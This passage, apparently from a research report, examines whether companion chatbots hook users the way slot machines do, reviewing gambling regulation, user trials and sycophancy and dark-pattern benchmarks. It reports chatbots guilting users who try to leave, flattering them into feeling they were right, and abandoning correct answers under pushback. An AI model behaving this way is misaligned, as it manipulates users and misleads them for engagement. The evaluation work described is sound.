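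Nevada then banned Universal's method but left clustering legal. Harrigan reports that Ontario's 2007 draft standards let a jackpot symbol appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often as on it, while Australia and New Zealand banned displays that improperly suggest a near miss.

From a player's point of view, there was little difference between Universal's machines and IGT's, but the distinction made more sense as a rule about honesty. Ed Allen, who ran the regulator's laboratory, said that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting symbols on the winning line, which Universal's program made impossible. The evidence on near misses remains weak, but a rule against misleading displays could be based on what the program did, so nobody had to prove that the machines were addictive. The same reasoning could apply to a companion chatbot that falsely claims to be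 suffering when a user leaves, even if researchers never establish that the claim causes compulsive use.

### How regulators test a machine

The Universal case depended on access to the program. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2023), only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new machine. The manufacturer must submit the software that runs on the machine, the source code written for it, the images, the rules and the payout tables. It must also explain in technical and plain language how the machine works, under penalty of perjury. The state can ask for two working models, take them apart and destroy components.

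An independent laboratory tests the machine against published technical standards. Laboratories need accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 and may not own a stake in a manufacturer or help design the games. The manufacturer pays the laboratory's fees. The state can also order a casino trial of up to 180 days before final approval.

Some requirements are exact. Every bet must return at least 75% of the money wagered in theory, which a laboratory can check from the payout table:

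Share paid back = sum of (probability of each result × prize for a one-unit stake)

Harrigan describes a design in which three 64-position reels give 262,144 combinations, one of which is the jackpot. If the jackpot pays 1,000 times the stake, it adds 1,000 ÷ 262,144, or about 0.4 percentage points, to the share of stakes paid back. A computer can easily add up the contributions of all the other combinations too, but a tester playing once every six seconds would need about 437 hours on average to see the jackpot once.

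Design documents can also reveal choices that players can't easily see. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the design documents for slot machines in Ontario, which let them study near misses and disguised losses from the machines' specifications.

Approval covers a particular version of a game, so a manufacturer needs new approval to change how the game decides wins and losses. Changes to graphics, sound and animation generally don't need new approval unless players rely on those elements to understand the game. That exemption makes sense for protecting the odds but is less suitable for preventing compulsive play, since sound appears to be much of what makes a disguised loss feel like a win.

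Nevada's tests mainly check that a machine is fair and reliable and that its rules are accurately described. A machine can pass all of them and still be very hard to stop playing. Finding out whether a game is harmful requires studying players. *Short-term cognitive impacts of electronic gaming machines* recommends laboratory studies of new gambling products before regulators license them. It compared ordinary slot machines with ones that involve some skill and found no difference in how immersed people felt straight after playing. A laboratory study like this could detect an obvious short-term effect, but not a habit that takes months to develop.

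Laboratories can also fail to test products properly. The journalist Roedel (2018) reported in *Nevada Gaming Commission Fines New Jersey-Based Company $150,000* that Gaming Laboratories International, a licensed testing company, had agreed to pay a fine for approving a cash wagering system without doing the required tests. The state could penalise the company because the company had a licence and the state had defined what it had to test.

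### British limits on slot features

Britain has gone further than Nevada in regulating features that might encourage excessive play. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14*, part of its technical standards for online gambling, requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one slot game and the next. Players must press the button again for every game, and software may not offer a "turbo" mode that shows the result sooner. It also may not celebrate a payout no larger than the stake.

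Under the same standard, gambling products must not encourage customers to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. The Commission gives the example of offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. In the tests by De Freitas and colleagues, several companion apps did much the same when users said goodbye, offering a secret or pleading with them to stay.

Most of the slot rules took effect in October 2021. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) reported some evidence of less intense play. The share of stakes at the highest values fell, as did the share of sessions longer than an hour. Surveys found no significant loss of enjoyment, and the speed limit had not led people to bet more on each game. However, overall engagement with slots increased.

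These results are encouraging but don't establish how well the rules worked. The Commission compared behaviour before and after the change, so other changes over those months could have contributed. It also introduced several restrictions at once, which makes their individual effects hard to separate. The results suggest that a regulator can remove some intensifying features without ruining the product for most people.

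The Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* extends the approach with a five-second minimum for other online casino games, apart from poker between players, and wider limits on autoplay, turbo features and the celebration of losses. Britain also now limits stakes on online slots. According to the law firm Wiggin, the maximum became £5 in April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 the following month.

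### Scoring a game by its features

Some researchers have tried to combine features into a single measure of risk. Around 2010, a group led by the psychologist Gerhard Meyer developed a tool called AsTERiG. They surveyed experts in several rounds to choose and weight ten features, including how often people can bet, and checked the choices against data from gamblers. An assessor rates a game on each feature and adds up the weighted ratings, so a regulator can compare a weekly lottery with a slot machine on the same scale.

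Experts already know that slot machines are associated with gambling problems and are likely to give weight to the features that slot machines have, so a tool built this way can rank familiar games correctly. A correct ranking doesn't show that a redesigned game with a lower score would harm fewer people.

Auer and Griffiths tested how well games' features predict players' behaviour, using records of 763,490 sessions by 43,731 customers of a European gambling website, covering 598 games. The features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people placed in a session. Even that may overstate their predictive power, because one of the features was the average length of sessions on each game, which partly measures players' behaviour. A more flexible statistical model explained 26%, but it also used information about the session itself, such as the player's largest win.

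A feature can explain little of the variation in betting and still be harmful. Suppose that half of all sessions are on games with some feature and average 165 bets, while the other half average 125. The feature is associated with 32% more betting, but if the standard deviation across all sessions is 200 bets, it explains only 1% of the variation (20² ÷ 200²). It could still matter a great deal across a large population, but it wouldn't reveal which players were in trouble. A risk score for chatbots would probably have the same weakness, since one user may spend all night with a companion that another finds tedious.

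### The analogy with chatbots

The argument that some chatbots work like slot machines has three premises:

1. Some features make people gamble more than they want to.
2. Chatbots can have equivalent features.
3. The equivalent features affect chatbot users through the same mechanisms.

The evidence moderately supports the claim about gambling. Fast games and disguised losses affect how people play or perceive a game, and some problem gamblers report finding it harder to stop when play is fast and accompanied by sound. But most experiments measure arousal or how much people play, not whether they played more than they wanted to. The near-miss effect is too uncertain to support much of the argument.

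It is easier to find possible equivalents in chatbots, as the table shows.

| Gambling feature | Possible chatbot equivalent | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Redoing a reply in the hope of a better one | The app's regenerate button and the randomness in text generation |
| Unpredictable rewards | A companion that is affectionate only some of the time | Weights or system prompt |
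| Fast play | Replies that arrive immediately | The operator's computers and app |
| Near misses | A character that almost reveals a secret, then changes the subject | Weights or system prompt |
| Losses presented as wins | Enthusiastic praise when the user's problem remains unsolved | Weights or system prompt |
| Autoplay | Messages from a character while the user is away | App |

Regenerating a reply is perhaps the most literal match to playing a gambling machine. Chatbot software usually chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a dull reply and then a delightful one. If a user loves about one reply in five, pressing the button resembles playing a machine that pays out with probability 1/5. A publisher could also fine-tune a model to be cold in most conversations and loving in a few, which would make affection intermittent without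 a button, but the training examples would have to be chosen carefully.

A chatbot feature can resemble one in a gambling machine without having the same effect. Chai's own trials provide some evidence against comparing regeneration to playing a slot machine. When Chai chose replies that users were unlikely to regenerate, regeneration fell and retention rose. If regeneration hooked people as a slot machine does, reducing it might have made them less likely to return. The replies probably also improved, so the trials don't rule out some compulsive use of the button. But most users seem to have regenerated replies because they were dissatisfied with them.

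The most obvious objection to the analogy is that chatbot users don't stake money on each reply. A slot player's expected loss grows with every play, so a regulator can assume that slower play saves the player money. An extra hour with a chatbot may cut into a user's sleep, or it may help them finish an essay. Schüll's interviews weaken this objection a little, since many regular gamblers cared more about staying at the machine than about winning. Time can therefore be part of both the attraction and the harm. But much of the damage from gambling comes from financial loss, which has no equivalent in most chatbots.

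Chatbot replies are also open-ended. A spin on a slot machine can only win or lose, while a reply can teach, comfort or amuse someone, and the user may return because it was useful. In a long conversation, it is hard to tell what the "reward" is or whether the user was waiting for it. A researcher running a gambling experiment can set the chance of a win at 20% and count what follows, but two people studying a chatbot may disagree about which replies were wins.

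Video games may be a closer comparison, because they mix unpredictable rewards with content that people enjoy. *Response to the Regulation of Video Games* says that developers give out rewards at irregular intervals to encourage long-term play. It adds that almost all the literature on excessive gaming has methodological problems, partly because researchers had no agreed diagnosis.

The claim that the same mechanisms operate in chatbots is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to one of two companions that express the same total amount of affection, one at a steady rate and the other at unpredictable moments. If unpredictability works as it does in gambling, users of the second companion should find it harder to stop, even if they don't enjoy it more. Until someone finds such an effect, the gambling literature is more useful for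 choosing which features to test than as evidence that those features cause harm in chatbots.

### Which machine tests would work on a published model

A tester can download a community release to inspect it, whereas Harrigan and Dixon needed a freedom-of-information request to study Ontario's slot machines. But a model has no payout table. The 262,144 combinations on a slot machine are easy to list, while a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10⁵¹⁷ possible replies of 100 tokens, with no agreed value for each one. An inspector can calculate the probability of any particular reply, but can't add up the results to find the share of conversations that are manipulative. The inspector has to estimate that share from samples, and the estimate depends on which conversations they choose.

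Testers can check fixed features in a similar way. To adapt the British rule about customers who want to stop, a tester could say goodbye to a model several hundred times and count the replies that press the user to stay. The model might pass if no more than 1% of replies did so. This result would be a statistical estimate, whereas a tester can measure the minimum time between spins almost exactly. It would also apply only to the system prompt, settings and type of user tested. Speed limits and bans on unprompted messages would have to apply to the app, because the downloaded model controls neither the speed of the exchange nor when messages are sent.

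A tester could also certify a particular version by publishing the hash of its model file, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one weight does. Users could then check that the file they downloaded is the one that passed. The certificate should include the recommended system prompt and settings, because a new prompt can completely change how a companion treats its users. Nevada can exempt most changes to a gambling machine's sound and graphics because they don't alter the odds.

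Modified copies make this much less useful. Even EmerV's adapter and merged file would need separate certificates. Anyone else could compress the model differently or merge it with another one, and each copy would have a new hash. Many of these copies would behave almost identically to the certified model, but others might not, and nobody could tell from the hash how much the behaviour had changed. Nevada can insist on approving modifications because relatively few companies make slot machines and casinos may use only approved machines.

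Licensing is even harder to copy. A manufacturer pays for tests because it can't sell machines in Nevada without them, and both manufacturers and laboratories risk fines. A hobbyist who uploads a companion adapter doesn't need a licence and usually earns no income that could pay for a laboratory. The hub could refuse to host untested models, but publishers could move the files elsewhere. A company that runs the model in a commercial app is easier to identify and more able to pay, and it may have legal duties to its users. It also controls the prompt, the speed and the notifications, so a test of its finished product would cover much more of what users experience.

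## What engaging chatbots do to their users

The gambling evidence can suggest which chatbot features to test, but only studies of chatbot users can show whether those features do harm. The most informative studies randomly assign people to use different chatbots, or to use a chatbot or not, and follow them for weeks. They measure several outcomes, including attachment, judgement and loneliness, and a chatbot may affect one without affecting the others.

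### A month with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of the trials described here. They took one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied how strongly its replies encouraged a bond with the user. Comparing two commercial companions would have told them little, because such products differ in many ways.

They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity while it processes text. If h is the activity at a chosen layer of the model and v is the vector, the model continues from

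h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The team learned v from about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more inclined to claim feelings, and negative values make it cold and formal. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A written instruction would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to stop following one. When simulated users asked models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

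The main trial assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one strength for four weeks of short weekday conversations. It also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

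| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
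| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

The average for engagingness obscures how much the relationship-seeking models' lead shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder models rose by 0.19.

The researchers detected no improvement in people's lives from any of this. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 for social health, with a margin of 0.06. The trial therefore rules out all but very small average effects at this level of use. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but that benefit shrank over the month.

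Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group improved rather than that the personal group was harmed. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

### Wanting and liking

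Dependence can develop when people keep wanting something they like less and less. To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was how much people agreed each week with a statement about feeling sad that the conversations were finished.

That sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Excitement also fades and attachment grows in healthy friendships, but friends would be expected to feel better understood over time. In this study, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. This is a large part of why the team sees early signs of dependence.

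They also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. 44% said goodbye, though it took extra time for no extra pay. The odds of this were twice as high as after a single session, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain it. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately relationship-seeking model. The warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average, because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest one.

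For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell. Relationship-seeking models increased the size of this group by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 exposed. When people also discussed personal matters, which is closer to how people use companion apps, it was one extra person for every 11.

The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise in sadness and a tiny fall in enjoyment were enough to count someone among the 23%, whether or not they had become dependent. The trial also fixed the length and number of conversations and paid people to attend, so it couldn't detect the most obvious sign of dependence, which is using the model more than intended. The trial is good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour causes attachment, but much weaker evidence that it causes compulsion.

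### Why moderate models and short tests mislead

People's attachment to the model, how engaging they found it and their intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at the moderate strength, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people found the model less appealing and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human.

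A search for the most extreme behaviour could therefore miss the most effective models. If a model hub scored every companion release for relationship-seeking and inspected the top 1%, it would mostly find caricatures, such as characters who declare their love in the second message. It would miss a restrained companion that more people would become attached to.

Ordinary models are also getting closer to the most effective strength. GPT-4.1 scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, each given 100 prompts, from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's normal behaviour to the peak. A publisher could reach the peak with a small further change, and the result might not look unusual beside other models.

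The peak's location is less certain than its existence, because the trial tested only five strengths, on one model and a cross-section of British adults. People who seek a romantic companion may well prefer a higher strength.

Sycophancy tests may help auditors detect some relationship-seeking models that ordinary benchmarks would miss. The steered model's score on these tests rose steadily with steering strength (λ), from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, within which scores on most knowledge and reasoning tests changed little.

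Someone who compared the models after one session would have seen the 11-point lead and overestimated the leading models' lasting appeal. A publisher who chooses between versions by quick side-by-side votes, as in Chaiverse's contest, may therefore select for a quality that users tire of. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this problem runs through chatbot training generally. Ratings of single replies are plentiful and easy to collect, while signs of regret or progress appear weeks later and may never be collected.

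A short test can also miss attachment. A single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of use did. The users changed while the model's weights stayed the same, so running more prompts through the model would not have revealed the effect.

### Flattering advice

Besides the risk of attachment, a chatbot that flatters people may give them bad advice about others, as Cheng and colleagues found in two experiments that followed their survey of 11 models. Part of that survey used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

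In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed people's ratings relative to the other group.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
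|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Unsurprisingly, the effects were smaller for real conflicts, since people already had opinions about them. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many people failed to apologise as a result. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may help explain the effect.

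Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. User ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that had made them less willing to make amends. The effect held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so it doesn't seem limited to unusually gullible people.

Lonely users may get the least honest advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same Reddit disputes twice, first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. The models dropped between 28% and 46% of their critical judgements when the user was the person responsible. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely raised that rate by another 13 percentage points on average, more than any other emotion tested. The study had no human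 participants, so it doesn't show how lonely people would react to such advice.

### Trials of companionship and loneliness

Some studies have found that AI companions help their users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a companion app reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those who hadn't been given it. That app was built to improve wellbeing, so the results may not apply to one built for engagement.

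A two-week trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia was less favourable. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), nearly 300 first-term students texted another student, chatted daily with a supportive AI companion or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely, and the companion helped no more than the journal. But the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured people.

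These findings are compatible because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely two weeks later. The mood benefit in the British trial similarly faded.

The best-known trial of ChatGPT can't establish whether using it makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence, whichever version they had. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. As *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, the trial also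 had no group that stayed off chatbots, so it couldn't compare using one with not using one.

The same paper describes a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. If this result holds up, a loneliness questionnaire could miss some of the harm, because a person's friendships may get worse without the person feeling lonely.

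### Whether loneliness comes first

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower wellbeing. Heavy use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, so time spent was not in itself the problem.

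Sharing more personal information with a chatbot went with slightly higher wellbeing among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship (a coefficient of +0.08), but with clearly lower wellbeing among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Many of these users were probably in trouble before they opened the app, so confiding in a chatbot may not have caused their lower wellbeing. The result also rests on only about 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and it was not significant when the team identified companionship from users' own descriptions instead.

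Following people over time can help separate cause from effect. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or filled a gap that friends had left. Engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing in the second. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out between surveys, mostly because they had left the recruitment site.

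Loneliness and social chatbot use may well increase each other. The article *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), published by the app maker veisund, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. In the study, social chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later use.

The clearest evidence that chatbots can cause loneliness comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. After the ban, the two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks later, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and overall wellbeing did not change significantly.

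The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. It also has little to do with companionship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact by being useful, even if it doesn't flatter users or encourage attachment, so greater loneliness among a model's users would be weak evidence that someone had trained it for engagement.

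### The dispute over addiction

Some commentators already treat heavy chatbot use as a form of addiction. *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026), written by an academic for CNA, cites substantial data linking it to addictive behaviour. Chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, but the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is a reasonable comparison. It requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to gaming over other activities, and continued use despite harm. The pattern must also cause significant impairment, normally over at least a year. The table applies these criteria to chatbots and adds withdrawal, which people often associate with addiction.

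| Criterion | Evidence among chatbot users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | Teenagers' posts about wanting to stop using Character.AI | The posters were already worried |
| Priority over other activities | Less in-person contact among engaged companion users; more contact after giving up ChatGPT | The first may reflect existing isolation, and the second is a small effect |
| Use despite harm | Rising wanting and falling liking in the British trial | Enjoying something less is not harm |
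| Significant impairment | Families' accounts of lost sleep, withdrawal and breaks with reality | Individual cases can't show how common this is |
| Withdrawal | Sadness at the end of the British trial | People feel sad at many endings |

Kirk and colleagues are themselves cautious about the comparison with addictive drugs. A larger dose of an addictive drug usually strengthens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking model put people off. They also found no harm to wellbeing on average, and suggest that the usual problem may be that chatting takes time from healthier activities. They add that vulnerable people may fare much worse than the average participant.

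The ChatGPT trial offers some evidence against widespread loss of control. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% avoided AI assistants completely. However, Zhao and colleagues paid them $80 for doing so and recruited only people willing to give up AI for money, which probably excluded anyone who felt unable to stop. A similar trial with devoted users of companion apps might have quite different results.

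Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Some questions need self-reports, because only the user knows whether they wanted to stop, but self-reports are less reliable about behaviour. Interviews and surveys can suffer from faulty recall, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) notes. In the Character.AI survey, only 12% of people chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. After the ChatGPT ban ended, people in the two-week group reported using AI less than the others did, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference between the groups.

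Many heavy users show no sign of harm, and the experiments have found attachment and small negative social effects rather than loss of control, so on present evidence "addiction" is the wrong word for heavy use in general. Some people seem to use chatbots compulsively, and their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but nobody has a good estimate of how many people this affects. A better trial would ask people in advance how much they wanted to use a companion, randomly assign them to a more or less relationship-seeking one, and let them talk for as long as they liked. If people exceeded their own limits more often with the more relationship-seeking companion, that would be direct evidence that it causes compulsive engagement.

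## Behavioural tests for flattery, retention and attachment

Few community releases will get a month-long trial with human users, but a prompt test is far cheaper. A tester sends the model a set of messages, and another language model, the judge, labels the replies. Researchers have built several such tests for flattery and companionship. These tests measure only the model's behaviour, so a tester needs to know how reliable the labels are and whether the behaviour is closely linked to holding people's attention.

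### From one prompt to a DarkBench score

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench* to test chatbots for dark patterns. They wrote sample prompts for six categories, used language models to generate more like them and reviewed the results. The finished set has 660 prompts. The categories most relevant here are user retention, sycophancy and anthropomorphism, in which a chatbot presents itself as a person. The other three are bias towards the developer's own products, harmful content and distorting a text that the user wanted rephrased or summarised.

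In one user-retention prompt, the user asks the chatbot to talk to them every day because it seems friendly. Meta's Llama 3 70B included "I'd be delighted to chat with you every day!" in its reply, while Claude 3 Opus thanked the user but declined to commit to daily chats. Kran and colleagues present Llama's reply as an example of the user-retention dark pattern and Claude's as a contrast. A judge model reads each prompt and reply and answers yes or no to whether the chatbot tries to "foster a sense of friendship with the user", which could increase use. A model's score is the percentage of yes answers across the 110 prompts in the category. Llama 3 70B scored 97% for user retention.

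The 2025 study tested 14 models that are now mainly of historical interest. On average, they scored 77% for user retention, 35% for anthropomorphism and 13% for sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is low partly because the prompts only invite agreement with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A model can reject all of these claims and still flatter users in other ways, such as by praising a bad business plan.

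The name "user retention" is misleading because the category doesn't measure whether users come back. Its prompts ask for friendship or emotional support, so a kind reply to a lonely person can count against a model. The category also isn't designed to test what happens when a user tries to leave. Kran and colleagues left out confirmshaming partly because they thought chatbots rarely used that kind of emotional manipulation, but the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested often used guilt when users said goodbye.

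*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expands the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The new categories cover evasive answers, taking advantage of a user's ignorance and misleading displays of reasoning, so they add little to tests for attachment. Three judge models now vote on each reply, which is a more useful change.

The team tested nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025. User retention was the most common pattern, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, while anthropomorphism appeared in only 4% and 2% of replies. Models apparently often accept the role of friend without claiming to be human. In English, user-retention scores for open models ranged from 60% for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Qwen model scored nine points lower in Chinese, so comparisons between models need to use the same language.

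### SycEval, the Perez tests and ELEPHANT

In SycEval, a model answers a maths or medical question, and the tester then challenges the answer with rebuttals of increasing strength: a flat contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a made-up citation. The original score counts any change between right and wrong, in either direction. Yang and colleagues used only the "regressive" rate, which counts correct answers that the model abandoned. This measures sycophancy better, because a model should correct its mistakes.

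Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the grader. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated SycEval with 400 questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. At the strongest level of pushback, GPT-4o counted 93 items as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same answers, counted only 40. The team's own judge found no sycophancy in 20 of those 40, and the researchers checked these 20 by hand. Luna had properly corrected a mistake in nine of them, and in the other 11 it had kept its correct answer but the grader had marked the reply as wrong.

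Even a perfect grader couldn't show why a model changed its answer. Batzner and colleagues point out that questions such as "Are you sure?" don't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. This is a problem for community releases because clumsy fine-tuning can make a model less reliable. A tester could ask each question several times without pushback and check how often the answer changes.

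In each Perez test prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the percentage of choices that match the user's view. The format is easy to grade and lets testers change only the user's stated opinion. However, people rarely ask for advice by giving a short biography and two options, and Batzner and colleagues warn that such tests can confuse sycophancy with ordinary personalisation.

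ELEPHANT is closer to the conversations people have with AI companions. It measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, using about 3,000 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom others judged to be in the wrong, and nearly 3,800 statements that rest on questionable assumptions. A judge checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. A separate part presents 1,591 disputes from both sides to test whether the model tells each party they did nothing wrong, which would show that it sides with whoever is asking.

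The checks on individual replies penalise kindness. Pulipaka and colleagues had Luna write two equally warm replies to each of 50 ELEPHANT prompts, one with a justified conclusion and one that simply endorsed the user. The validation check flagged all the justified replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing check did better, flagging 10% of the justified replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but in a second experiment it flagged at least 70% of correct replies in every style the team tried. A companion release with a high validation score may therefore be merely sympathetic. The two-sided disputes are better evidence of flattery, because a warm tone alone doesn't make a model contradict itself.

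### Tests of companion behaviour

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) specifically tests companionship behaviour. Its 31 behaviours and 368 prompts are based on psychological theory and user data. A judge labels each reply as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. The labels are useful for testing community releases because they show whether a model ever sets limits as well as whether it is affectionate. HumaneBench is broader, and respect for users' attention is one of the principles it scores.

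INTIMA uses single prompts, but attachment usually develops over many messages. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 chatbots in 20-turn conversations with simulated users, played by a language model they had trained on real users' messages. Each simulated user has private worries and reveals them only if the chatbot shows understanding. The user withdraws if the chatbot is judgemental, lectures or rushes them. Judges also score the chatbot on ten skills, including tactfully challenging someone.

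Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure overall was offering warm words in place of real support. This suggests playing an immersive character and being a good companion are different skills. But a high score doesn't rule out engagement-seeking. A chatbot that is good at getting people to confide in it does well on part of this test, and a publisher who wanted users to become attached might train for that skill.

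### Longer conversations

A test that scores only one reply can miss most of the flattery that appears later in a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues built FIGS from 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and the model replies to each. Depending on the replies, the user may repeat a request, mention distress or push for a preferred answer. A judge scores flattery separately from coldness, which means ignoring or distorting what the user has shared or overriding their choices. Scoring the two separately avoids ELEPHANT's problem of treating sympathy as a fault.

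The table shows the percentage of scenarios that eight models failed in September 2026, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to put accuracy first.

| Model | Flattery, ordinary prompt | Coldness, ordinary prompt | Flattery, accuracy prompt | Coldness, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
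| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 41.8 |

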